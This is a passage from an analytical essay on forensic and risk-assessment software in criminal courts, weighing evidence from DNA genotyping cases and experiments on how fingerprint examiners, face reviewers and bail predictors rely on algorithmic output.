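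*Pickett* did not settle the issue nationally, and Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that courts in other states had protected TrueAllele's code as a trade secret. New Jersey courts can still allow evidence from such software after *Pickett*. In the New Jersey Superior Court, Law Division's *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a trial judge held a hearing on STRmix and refused to exclude its results.

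### Two programs, one sample

Two programs can also give different results when neither has a known coding error. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal criminal case in which experts ran STRmix and TrueAllele on the same item of evidence. Both results favoured the hypothesis that the defendant had not contributed DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24 for that hypothesis, while TrueAllele gave one between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison.

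The difference could reverse the overall conclusion. Suppose the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 that the man had contributed. The STRmix result would reduce those odds to about 4 to 1, while the lowest TrueAllele figure would make them about 12,000 to 1 that he had not.

Thompson compared the results for each tested location in the DNA. He traced the gap to differences in the programs' modelling, their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and their analytical thresholds. An analytical threshold is the height a signal must reach before the software treats it as DNA rather than noise. TrueAllele had also used an ad hoc procedure at some locations. Thompson concluded that such results rest on many contestable assumptions.

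Defenders of both programs objected that Thompson had compared results the programs produced from different inputs. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"* that the outputs become more similar when the inputs do. Cybergenetics added that STRmix gave results more favourable to exclusion when it received more of the data.

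This is a good answer to the charge that the programs disagree wildly about identical data, but it doesn't remove the problem for a court. Somebody chose how much of the signal to give each program, and that choice helped to produce very different numbers. A judge who saw only one report would not know that another defensible choice could have changed the result so much.

### What code, validation and testing can reveal

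Reading the code shows whether a program does what its makers say it does, and is especially useful for finding undocumented rules like the one in New York's program. Upturn (2020), a group that filed a brief in *Pickett*, argues that bad software engineering can introduce fatal flaws even when the science is sound. A program can also carry out a poor method perfectly, and reading the code may not help with that. Waters (2026), in *Automating Junk Science*, argues that automating firearms examination hides the weakness of the underlying method without fixing it.

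In a validation study, researchers run a tool on cases where they know the answer and count its errors. This tests the method and the software together, but only on the kinds of case in the study. Suppose a fault affects one sample in 200. A study of 100 random samples has a 61 per cent chance of including no affected samples and so missing the fault. Developers may also change the program after the study. Upturn told the New Jersey court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

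Results from one place may not carry over to another, and Wisconsin had no study of its own on COMPAS. The Wisconsin court noted that a New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory, whereas a 2007 California study found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there. A later California study had better results for general reoffending, but the violence scale still fell short of the usual standard.

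In independent testing, someone outside the company runs the tool on cases they choose. They can change one assumption at a time, such as the number of people in a DNA mixture, and see how much the answer changes. This would expose the kind of sensitivity that Thompson found, without anyone having to read the code. Cybergenetics told the New Jersey court that it already lets people test TrueAllele online. However, testing may not explain why an answer changed, and in a real case nobody knows which answer is right.

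### Reliability or inspectability

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in trusting a tool's results even when the tool is too complex for anyone to follow. They developed it for computer simulations, which involve too many steps for a person to survey. On this view, the process must usually give correct results, and people must have good grounds for thinking that it does, such as tests against known answers and a record of past successes and failures.

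The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should instead use interpretable models, which a person can follow from the inputs to the result. She and the law professor Brandon Garrett have developed this argument for criminal justice. For example, a score might add two points for a pending charge and one for a missed court date. A defendant could then see that a charge recorded by mistake had added two points to his score, and a judge who had already considered the missed court date could see that the score counted it too. Busuioc also recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models.

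A reliabilist can reply that a formula may be easy to read and still predict badly. Human experts are opaque as well. A fingerprint examiner cannot fully describe how she recognises a match, and the judges in the anchoring experiments did not notice what had influenced them. If courts accept such people because of their training and record, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate machine because nobody can follow its workings. A ban on opaque programs could also hurt defendants, since both programs in the case Thompson studied produced evidence in the defendant's favour.

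Rudin's side has a strong answer in the legal setting, where a tool's record is often poor evidence because courts rarely learn about their mistakes. Even a good record gives only an average, so it does not show whether a clerk entered the wrong number in a particular case or whether the defendant is unlike the people in the study. Someone facing prison also has a claim to contest the reasons for it, and a good average does not let them do that.

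Courts would probably lose little accuracy by insisting on interpretable models for risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report mixed evidence on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and suggest that it has little advantage when the data consist of a few facts such as age and criminal history. It offers the largest gains with images, sound and text. A ban on complex models would therefore reduce accuracy much more in face recognition, where courts have to rely more on testing.

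Durán and Formanek's argument does not justify keeping a simple formula secret. It concerns processes that people cannot follow, and people could apparently follow COMPAS if its formula were disclosed. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to collect the evidence of reliability that a reliabilist needs.

### How opacity could lead to overreliance

Opacity does the most harm when people cannot check an output another way. A fingerprint examiner may not know how AFIS calculated a similarity score, but she can compare the two prints herself. A lawyer who doesn't know how a language model works can still look up the cases it cites. A judge has no comparable way to check that a defendant's risk is 8 out of 10, so she needs other clues that the score might be wrong.

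Opacity removes many of those clues. If the judge could see the factors and their weights, she might notice that most of the score came from one bad month ten years ago, or that it repeated something already in the file. A DNA analyst who saw that her program had dropped part of a profile would have a reason to ask why. When only the final number is visible, a faulty result looks like a sound one. Cofone notes in *AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2021) that such errors lead people to distrust an algorithm, but opacity can hide them.

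But opacity could also lead people to rely on algorithms too little. A judge may ignore a score because nobody can explain it to her, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention opacity as a possible reason courts have been slow to adopt machine learning. A clear explanation, however, might make a wrong answer more persuasive.

No study appears to have shown that opacity causes judges or forensic examiners to overrely on a tool. Hefetz argues that opaque systems are harder to understand and contest, but did not test whether people defer to them more. Researchers would have to give similar professionals the same outputs, some of them wrong, and show only half of them how the tool reached those outputs. If opacity causes overreliance, the other half would follow more of the wrong outputs. Comparing courts that use COMPAS with courts that use the Public Safety Assessment would not isolate the effect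 of opacity, because the tools differ in other ways, as do the judges and local rules. Experiments on the effects of explanations come closer, but many of their participants were not legal professionals.

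## Experiments on fingerprint and face matching

Fingerprint and face comparisons suit experiments better than most legal decisions. Whether two prints came from the same finger has a definite answer, so researchers who know it can count an examiner's mistakes. They can also change what the computer displays without changing the prints. But few professionals have taken part in these experiments, and most participants have been students or online volunteers. The main exception is a study of fingerprint examiners who did not know they were being studied.

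### The covert AFIS study

Dror and Wertheim inserted altered candidate lists into the routine work of 23 experienced fingerprint examiners, who believed the marks came from real cases. This matters because people who know a case is invented have less reason to be influenced by its details.

The first experiment used 160 marks of medium or low quality. For each mark, the researchers searched a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints and produced a list of 10 or 20 candidates. They then made five versions of each list, one without a true match and four with the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions, so the researchers could compare judgements of the same pair of prints in different positions. The examiners had to call every candidate an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match.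 They made 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved a true match.

The examiners missed 27.4 per cent of the true matches, either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive. Position had no significant effect on this rate. They missed 26.2 per cent at the very top, 28.3 per cent near the top, 31.3 per cent near the bottom and 26.3 per cent at the very bottom. But with only about 460 true matches in each position, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference of a few percentage points.

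The examiners spent longer on a true match when it came first than when the same print appeared lower down. They were also more likely to miss a match when they compared prints quickly, and the gap between the top position and the others was widest in these quick comparisons. Dror and Wertheim conclude that a low position led some examiners to spend less time on a print and therefore to miss more matches.

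The evidence for that last step is weak. The researchers did not control how long examiners looked, and they acknowledge that the link between speed and error is only a correlation. A very poor mark might lead an examiner both to dismiss a print quickly and to miss a match. The researchers also merged the three lower positions into one group after seeing that the top position stood out in the timing data. If low positions had caused many misses in this way, the overall miss rates should have differed more than they did.

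### How few errors carry the claim

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, fewer than one in every 1,000 comparisons, and these clustered in the first two positions. In 37 of them, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list. Examiners knew that this was impossible, so they had probably clicked the wrong button or clicked twice. Without these cases, 12 remain, still mostly near the top. Dror and Wertheim are unsure about excluding the 37, since a careless click on the first print may itself reflect what the examiner expected to find, so they report both counts.

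The clustering may have another cause. The non-matching candidates seem to have stayed in the software's order of similarity, so errors may have been more common at the top because those prints looked most like the mark, not because of their position.

Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors occurred on lists where the true match, a more similar print, was lower down. If similarity alone drove the errors, they argue, examiners would have made them only when the true match was absent. This does not follow, because the examiners judged the candidates separately. Someone could accept a look-alike in first place and then fail to recognise the true match in eighth, and examiners failed to recognise more than a quarter of true matches overall. There were also very few such cases. On the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications, and none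 remained after the researchers removed the likely clerical errors. On the 10-candidate lists, the effect of position was not statistically significant with or without those errors.

Two further experiments used new marks and changed other features of the lists. In some lists, the researchers shuffled the candidates so that rank was no longer related to similarity. In others, they spread the scores further apart.

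| Experiment | What the researchers changed | True matches missed | False identifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position of the true match | 502 of 1,832 (27.4%) | 49 |
| 2 | Order of candidates and spread of scores | 304 of 1,224 (24.8%) | 31 |
| 3 | Position, order and spread of scores | 285 of 1,832 (15.6%) | 22 |

In the second experiment, false identifications again clustered near the top of the list. The shuffled lists could have shown whether rank or similarity was responsible, but with only 31 errors the researchers could not analyse those lists separately. Shuffling raised the odds of missing a true match by nearly half. But it also lowered the average score beside the true match from about 2,900 to about 1,500, so examiners who missed a match on a shuffled list might have been responding to the order or the scores. In the third experiment, the order, the position and the spread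 of scores each had no significant overall effect on misses.

Spreading the scores did not significantly change the miss rate in either experiment. Dror and Wertheim conclude that scores influence examiners less than ranking does. Gibb and Riemen still regard the score as a possible source of bias, and describe a police fingerprint service that is considering whether to hide it.

Across the three experiments, the examiners made 102 false identifications in about 165,600 comparisons. This is a low error rate, but 102 errors are a small sample for working out what causes them. Later summaries can make the result sound firmer. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top of the list, whether or not it was the true match. But in the first experiment, examiners missed true matches at the very top about as often as at the very bottom. The study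 gives good evidence that rank affects how long examiners look at a print, and suggestive evidence that it affects whom they wrongly identify.

The danger in ordinary casework could be greater or smaller than in this study. A database of 3,000 people contains few close look-alikes, whereas the search that led to Brandon Mayfield covered tens of millions of prints. Some laboratories also let examiners stop once they have found a match, so an examiner who wrongly accepts the first print would never reach the true match below it. But the true match usually comes first in a real search, so spending more time on the first print is partly sensible. Dror and Wertheim thought it was too early to recommend changes in practice based on this study alone.

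Information from people may influence examiners more than a print's place in a list. In a 2006 experiment by Itiel Dror and David Charlton, examiners changed 17 per cent of their judgements after hearing of a confession or an alibi. The largest gap between list positions in the AFIS study was about five percentage points. The two figures measure different things, and some of the 17 per cent may arise because people do not always judge the same evidence the same way twice. Still, it makes sense that a confession would have more influence, because it suggests an answer outright, while examiners know that most candidates on an AFIS list are wrong.

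### Reviewing a list of faces

Most people are poor at matching strangers' faces, even without misleading software output. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, measured how well people review the output of a system that screens Australian passport applications for fraud. The software searched more than a million passport photographs for the faces most like an applicant's. Participants saw the applicant's photograph above those of eight candidates and had 18 seconds to pick the match or decide that there was none. Half of the candidate lists contained an earlier photograph of the applicant, often taken many years before.

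Untrained participants answered 47.6 per cent of the lists correctly. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better, at 48.1 per cent, and long-serving officers were no more accurate than recent recruits. Seven specialist facial examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, answered 69.1 per cent correctly. They overlooked the applicant as often as the other groups did, but chose the wrong person less often.

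In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people made errors on about 30 per cent of line-ups of ten photographs, all taken on the same day as the target's. The passport task was harder partly because faces age, and probably also because such a large database contains close look-alikes.

These results show that reviewers often face the kind of ambiguous evidence in which bias can change a decision. They do not show that the software biased anyone, because the researchers put the candidates in random order, displayed no scores, and had no comparison group that worked without the software. In real passport work, reviewers may be more likely to miss fraud because it is rare, perhaps one application in 400 by one estimate.

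### Scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka found that random confidence scores changed how people rated faces but not whom they chose. Their 149 participants, recruited online in the United States, believed that face recognition software had found three possible matches for a robber caught on camera. In one task, the scores were 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how closely each face resembled the robber, then said which of the three, if any, had committed the crime.

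Whichever face had a score of 98 received an average rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 for a score of 90 and 3.20 for 84. But of the 110 people who named somebody, 34.5 per cent chose the face with the highest score, 31.8 per cent the one with the middle score and 33.6 per cent the one with the lowest.

In the other task, the researchers replaced the scores with short biographies. One man had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison during the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. This time the information affected people's choices. Of the 84 people who named somebody, 51.2 per cent chose the man with similar convictions, about twice as many as chose either of the others. Yet the biographies affected the ratings less than the scores had. The average rating for the man with similar convictions was only 0.39 points above the Coast Guard veteran's, and the overall effect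 on ratings fell just short of statistical significance.

The experiment cannot establish that stories influence people more than numbers do. Every face in the score task was white and every face in the biography task was black, while most of the participants were white. People find it harder to match faces of another race, and hard judgements are easier to bias. The scores also ranged only from 84 to 98, so participants might have taken all three as strong matches. A score of 40 could have made them doubt a match in a way that a score of 84 did not.

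The wording of the question also matters, because participants were asked who committed the crime, and a record of similar robberies may be a reason to suspect someone regardless of his face. Some may have chosen the convicted man because they thought he was more likely to be the robber, not because the record changed what they saw. This would still be a problem in a real investigation, since a court would take the choice as a judgement about the face.

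Participants were not very attentive either. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake on a six-item attention check, but only 21 people would have passed, so they kept everyone. Inattention probably explains why the man in prison did not benefit from his perfect alibi. Some participants may have noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the dates.

Because none of the candidates was the robber, the experiment could not test whether accurate scores would have helped people find the right person. In the score task, 74 per cent accused the wrong one. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that their results understate the problem, because real systems return more candidates and closer look-alikes.

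### Labels that give a verdict

Other systems judge whether two faces match, as at a border gate. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 difficult pairs, and analysed the answers of the 343 who had correctly matched some celebrity faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

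When the two photographs showed different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person in 25 per cent of cases with a wrong label, 17 per cent with a correct label and 19 per cent with no label. When the photographs showed the same person, volunteers recognised this in 72 per cent of cases with a correct label and 66 per cent with a wrong one.

A label could have had this effect by distracting people from the faces, or by changing how much resemblance they required before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, separates the two. Let H be the share of true matches that people accept and F the share of non-matches that they accept. Then

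sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell matches from non-matches. The criterion measures how much resemblance they demand, and a lower value means that they accept more pairs.

With the label "same person", the volunteers' sensitivity was 1.24 and their criterion 0.05. With "different people", they were 1.38 and 0.27. Only the difference in the criterion exceeded the margin of error. This suggests that the volunteers could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label, but required a stronger resemblance to judge a match when the label was "different people". If this is right, telling reviewers to look more closely may not remove the bias.

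The two sources also swayed the volunteers equally, although 18 per cent said they distrusted other people to identify a face and only 8 per cent distrusted computers. People's stated trust in a machine may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them. The effect is also not limited to machines, since a colleague's opinion swayed the volunteers just as much.

In an earlier study by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann, people also followed on-screen labels, even when told to ignore them. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, report that after a round in which every label was correct and participants learned how well they had done, participants in that study made more errors when wrong labels appeared. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition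 algorithm decisions*, found that labels influenced people more when the faces were masked, as one would expect if people rely more on labels when they can see less.

A verdict may also influence decisions more than a score does. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies comparing similarity ratings with a plain "match" or "mismatch". Neither found that the ratings made people more accurate, but one found that the plain verdict biased their answers more. This fits the contrast between Howard's labels, which changed decisions, and the scores in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, which changed only ratings. People shown a score, unlike those shown a label, must decide for themselves how high a score counts as a match.

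### Good advice and bad advice

Using labels that are right half the time makes an experiment easier to interpret, but police forces would not buy a system that inaccurate. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, simulated a system that was right on 92.3 per cent of pairs and told their 129 online participants its accuracy. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

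The advice raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, with the largest gain when people had only two seconds to look. But a participant who copied the system every time would have scored 92.3 per cent. Hua and colleagues' counts imply that people took the system's advice only about half the time when their first answer was wrong and the system was right.

Participants were not much better at rejecting bad advice. On the pairs that the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its starting level after people saw the system's answer. Those who had called their first answer a guess were the most likely to switch. Time pressure did not significantly increase this loss, but each participant saw only six system errors, too few for a firm conclusion.

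Whether this counts as overreliance depends on the human's role. If the aim is average accuracy, the participants relied on the system too little. But if an agency uses a human to catch the system's errors, the participants relied on it too much, because seeing its answer made them less accurate on the cases it got wrong.

The experiment also made checking harder than usual. The faces disappeared before participants received the advice, so participants could not look at them again. In many investigations, an examiner can keep both photographs on the screen for as long as necessary.

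Kokje and colleagues tested whether people rely on a system differently depending on what they are told about its accuracy. In their first experiment, 94 participants, recruited from German universities, judged pairs of faces with advice from an algorithm that was right about 93 per cent of the time. The researchers described it as 95 per cent accurate in one block, 70 per cent in another and of unknown accuracy in a third. Participants received no advice in a fourth block.

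Participants responded to the stated accuracy figure. When they believed that the system was 70 per cent accurate rather than 95 per cent, they benefited less from its correct advice but were also harmed less by its wrong advice. An accuracy figure can therefore help people weigh advice sensibly, provided that it is true for the images they are comparing.

These participants were also much better at the task than Hua's. Without advice, 30 of the 94 were more accurate than the algorithm, and this rose to 40 when they had its advice but no accuracy figure. The photographs were evenly lit, full-face and closely cropped. The value of adding a human reviewer to a system seems to depend a good deal on how hard the images are.

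### Skill, training and the missing experiments

A suggestion may influence skilled people as much as others, even though they make fewer errors. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) examined this by showing 195 online participants short videos of people walking down a corridor. Before some of the decisions, participants read that someone exceptionally good at recognising faces had judged that the next face did or did not match the person in the video. When the face did match, being told so made participants more accurate, more confident and quicker.

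The researchers also gave everyone a standard test of face memory, and higher scores did not protect people from the statement's influence. Curley and colleagues conclude that superior ability does not protect people. But only one participant scored as highly as the "super-recognisers" some police forces employ, so the result concerns ordinary differences in ability.

Training may help protect suspects from a misleading score. The facial examiners in White's study were less inclined to pick the wrong face, and Stewart and Kukucka mention other evidence that professional examiners make more cautious decisions than novices. But they also cite the only study they know of that directly compared how susceptible forensic experts and novices are to bias, which found that biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as it affected students. That study used a mock crime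 scene, so its result may not apply to a facial examiner comparing two photographs.

Examiners and algorithms can be very accurate together if neither sees the other's answer first. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) reports that Phillips and colleagues achieved perfect accuracy on their test by combining the separate judgements of one facial examiner and one algorithm. A third party or a simple formula can combine judgements in this way. Most of the experiments on laypeople imitate a different arrangement, in which the examiner is shown the algorithm's answer and asked whether she agrees.

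It is hard to find a published experiment that gave trained facial examiners wrong output from an algorithm and compared them with examiners who saw no output. Hua and colleagues and Stewart and Kukucka call for tests with people with professional experience. Fingerprint research most needs a larger covert study with shuffled lists from a database of millions, where close look-alikes are common enough to produce more than a few dozen errors. White and colleagues suggest a practical way to do something similar with faces, in which managers could insert known matches into the lists that staff review at work and count how many the staff find.

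## Experiments with risk scores and official advice

Judges deciding on bail can't know what a defendant will do, so researchers test people's predictions on old cases with known outcomes. Participants read a vignette, a short description that usually gives the defendant's age, charge and criminal record. They then predict whether the defendant later offended or missed a court date, and some also see a risk score. Most participants have been laypeople recruited online.

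To measure reliance, researchers either ask the same person before and after she sees the score or compare people who see it with people who do not. Both methods show how far the score moved the prediction:

influence = (prediction with the score − prediction without it) ÷ (score − prediction without it)

Suppose that people who do not see the score put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, the score is 50 per cent, and people who see it answer 42 per cent. The score's influence is the 12-point shift divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that people ignored the score, and 1 that they adopted it. Unlike the agreement rate, this measure allows for what people would have predicted anyway. To judge whether 0.6 is too much, researchers also have to compare the accuracy of people with the score, people without it and the score alone.

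### A small share of changed answers

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans to predict whether each defendant in 50 real cases from Broward County, Florida, would commit a crime within two years. Participants then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the program was correct for 68 per cent of defendants, which is close to the accuracy of COMPAS.

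Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6 per cent. Their accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, which was lower than if they had copied the program every time.

The figure of 7.6 per cent understates the influence of the advice, because in 3,692 cases participants already agreed with the program and following its advice meant changing nothing. In the other 1,458 cases, they switched to the program's answer 340 times, or 23 per cent of the time. The remaining 50 changes went against the advice.

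Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also conclude that people followed the program more readily when it predicted no new crime, because 260 predictions changed from "yes" to "no" and only 130 from "no" to "yes". But participants had predicted reoffending much more often than the program did, which left more room for changes to "no". When the program predicted a crime and participants did not, disagreements fell by 26 per cent after they saw the advice, from 309 to 229. When participants predicted a crime and the program did not, disagreements fell by 18 per cent, from 1,149 to 939. On this measure, the program's advice had slightly more influence when it predicted a crime.

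People who kept their original answer became more confident when the program agreed with them and less confident when it disagreed.

In two follow-up experiments, the researchers tried to make people more responsive to the advice. Telling participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended made no detectable difference, and neither did paying them for correct predictions. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of changed predictions, to about 14–16 per cent. Each condition had only 20 participants, so the experiments are weak evidence that feedback and payment for accuracy have no effect. The effect of paying for agreement suggests a risk for courts and agencies, since officials whose managers question every override have a similar incentive to agree.

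Some participants faced a larger penalty for one kind of mistake. They predicted fewer crimes when the larger penalty was for wrongly predicting a crime, and more when it was for missing one. The penalties affected their predictions even before they saw the advice, but did not affect how often they changed their minds after seeing it.

### More accurate with the score, but less accurate than the score

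In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate, as a percentage, how likely defendants were to be arrested or miss a court date. Each worker read descriptions of 25 defendants whom American courts had released before trial. About half of the workers also saw the predictions of a statistical model that Green and Chen had built to resemble the risk assessment instruments in use.

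Green and Chen marked each prediction with the formula

mark = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 if he did neither. A confident correct answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer earns 0, and an answer of 50 per cent always earns 0.75. They also counted false positives, meaning defendants who did neither although the prediction put them on the high-risk side of 50 per cent.

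| Who made the prediction | Average mark | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score's average influence was 0.61, so people gave it more weight than their own judgement, but still too little if accuracy was the only aim. Of the workers who saw the score, 64 per cent had a lower average mark than the score and 24 per cent had a higher one. Those who said they simply followed it did best.

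The workers also could not judge how well they or the score had done. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to perform, and their opinion of the score's accuracy was unrelated to its accuracy on the defendants they had seen. The second result is less surprising, because nobody told them what had happened to those defendants. They were better at judging their own reliance. Workers who said the score had influenced them more had generally moved further towards it.

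In a larger experiment, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a risk score by having 1,156 people assess 40 defendants each. The average mark was 0.750 without the score and 0.774 with it. People who made their own prediction first and revised it after seeing the score averaged 0.782. Adding an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the score did not improve accuracy. The score alone had a mark of 0.803.

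In the sample of cases that Green and Chen used, 32.3 per cent of defendants were arrested or missed court. Someone who answered "30 per cent" for every defendant, without reading anything about them, would have averaged a mark of about 0.781. That is better than people who read each case with the score in front of them, and about as good as those who predicted first and revised. The score may therefore have helped people partly by correcting their sense of how common these outcomes were, and not only by helping them tell one defendant from another.

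### The defendant's race

In the first of these experiments, when the score was higher than the average prediction of people who had not seen it, it had more influence for black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups.

Higher scores raised predictions by an average of 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones, a small difference in practice. The difference was not statistically significant when Green and Chen counted each defendant once. It was significant when they counted every prediction separately, but that test is weaker because many predictions concerned the same defendant.

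Participants also went above the score more often for black defendants (30 per cent of cases) than for white defendants (22 per cent). Race had no significant effect on these departures once Green and Chen controlled for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants went above the score more often for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and black defendants had more of both on average. The score already included that record, so participants were counting it twice. This can produce a racial gap even among people who pay no attention to race.

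The larger experiment found a much wider racial gap. When people simply saw the score and it was higher than the unaided average, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38. Among people who made their own prediction first, the gap was only 0.07. The two gaps are not strictly comparable, because Green and Chen measured the first from another group's average and the second from each person's own first answer. But the average distance between people's final predictions and the score, which avoids this problem, also differed less by race among those who predicted first.

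Following higher scores more closely for black defendants is consistent with selective adherence. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, go further and say that participants in the first experiment agreed with the algorithm when it confirmed their prejudices. The experiment can't establish this, because Green and Chen did not measure anyone's prejudices. If participants had followed whichever scores fitted a stereotype, low scores should also have influenced them more for white defendants than for black ones, but in this experiment they did not.

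### Predictions and decisions

A risk score can change a judge's decision without changing her estimate of the risk. She may believe, both before and after seeing the score, that a defendant has a 30 per cent chance of missing court, but the score may lead her to think more about that risk and less about the job he would lose if jailed.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested for this kind of shift with 2,140 laypeople in simulations of two types of government decision. Seeing a risk assessment made participants give more weight to risk, which Green and Chen warn could widen racial disparities. Experiments in which participants only make predictions cannot detect this change, and a more accurate score would not prevent it.

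Whether the shift is harmful depends on the law. In some American jurisdictions, bail judges may consider only whether the defendant will flee or be arrested again, so a sharper focus on risk could be an improvement. Sentencing judges must also consider what punishment the crime deserves. If scores lead judges across a state to give more weight to risk, sentencing policy changes without a vote by the legislature.

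### Why the results differ

Agudo and colleagues see these experiments, and others by Skeem and colleagues and by Portela and colleagues, as signs that automation bias is weaker and less consistent in criminal justice than in fields such as aviation and medicine. They suggest that differences in method partly explain why studies disagree.

One such difference is the form of the answer. A change in only 7.6 per cent of predictions is compatible with an influence of 0.61, because a large shift in a percentage estimate can leave a yes-or-no prediction unchanged. Suppose someone puts a defendant's risk of offending at 70 per cent and then sees a score of 40 per cent. If she gives the score a weight of 0.6, her estimate falls to 52 per cent. A study that collects percentages would record a large shift, but one that collects yes-or-no predictions would show no reliance on the score, because she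 still predicts that he will offend.

The timing of advice may also matter. Participants in the Florida experiment answered before they saw the advice, and Agudo and colleagues think this may have reduced their reliance on it. Officials in real agencies usually see the system's assessment first and then confirm or modify it. In Agudo and colleagues' own experiments, wrong advice did more harm when participants saw it before making their judgement. But answering first does not make people ignore good advice, since the participants who did so in Green and Chen's larger experiment ended up the most accurate.

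People may also rely less on a tool if they know how often it is wrong. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants that the program erred in about a third of cases, and acknowledge that this may have discouraged its use. They defend the choice by saying that Wisconsin requires judges to receive such information, but the warnings required after *Loomis* do not include an accuracy rate. A judge who sees only "high risk" may therefore trust the score more than these participants did. Kokje and colleagues found a similar response to stated accuracy in face matching.

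Feedback has had mixed effects. It made no detectable difference in the Florida experiment, but in Green and Chen's larger one it lowered the average mark to 0.751, about the same as that of people who never saw a score. The answer scale probably explains this. A defendant either misses court or does not, so a participant who answered 40 per cent and then learns that the defendant appeared may feel she should have answered zero. After the first case, participants began to give more extreme answers and matched the score less often.

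Dyevre and Shahvaroughi nevertheless credit immediate feedback for laypeople's relatively good performance in an earlier experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which also used cases from Broward County. The later Florida results make this explanation look doubtful. Dressel and Farid's participants were right 62.1 per cent of the time, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' participants were right almost as often, 60.2 per cent of the time, without any feedback in the main experiment.

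It is also unclear how far results from laypeople apply to judges. Agudo and colleagues cite Green and Chen's work for the view that the two groups behave alike in this setting, but Green and Chen say in both 2019 papers that researchers still need to find out whether professionals behave the same way. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that laypeople are better subjects, because judges differ in their experience, their attitudes to jail and their familiarity with risk scores. This is not a strong reason to leave judges out, because random assignment would spread those differences evenly between the experimental groups, as it does with laypeople, if enough judges took part.

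### What a vignette leaves out

In Green and Chen's experiments, participants saw the five facts that the model used, plus the defendant's race and gender. They had almost no information that the model lacked, so their best strategy was usually to copy it. A judge, by contrast, may know that a defendant missed court because he was in hospital, or that he has just threatened a witness, and such facts can justify overriding the score. An experiment that leaves them out gives people little chance to override a score for good reasons, though it can still show that they do so for bad ones.

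Vignettes also leave out irrelevant details that may mislead a judge, such as a defendant's manner in the courtroom. Unaided judgement may therefore be worse in court than in an experiment, and if so, a score would be more useful there.

The cases are not typical either. Green and Chen could use only defendants whom courts had released, because nobody knows what the others would have done if released. This excludes many of the defendants who seemed most dangerous to judges, so it also leaves out some of the decisions in which a score might matter most.

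Finally, most participants spend less than an hour with a tool that an official might use for years. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied child protection workers in an American county whose computer system could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score made workers somewhat less likely to take up low-risk reports, but the effect faded after the first months, which a single-session experiment would not have shown.

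## Language models in legal work

A risk score gives a judge only a number, whereas a language model can also supply the reasoning, the citations and the finished paragraphs, so accepting its output may take no more than a signature. Checking it takes much longer. If a draft cites 20 cases, a lawyer has to find each one, read enough to see whether it supports the point, and then look for relevant cases that the draft left out. The last step is the hardest because nothing in the draft shows which precedents are missing.

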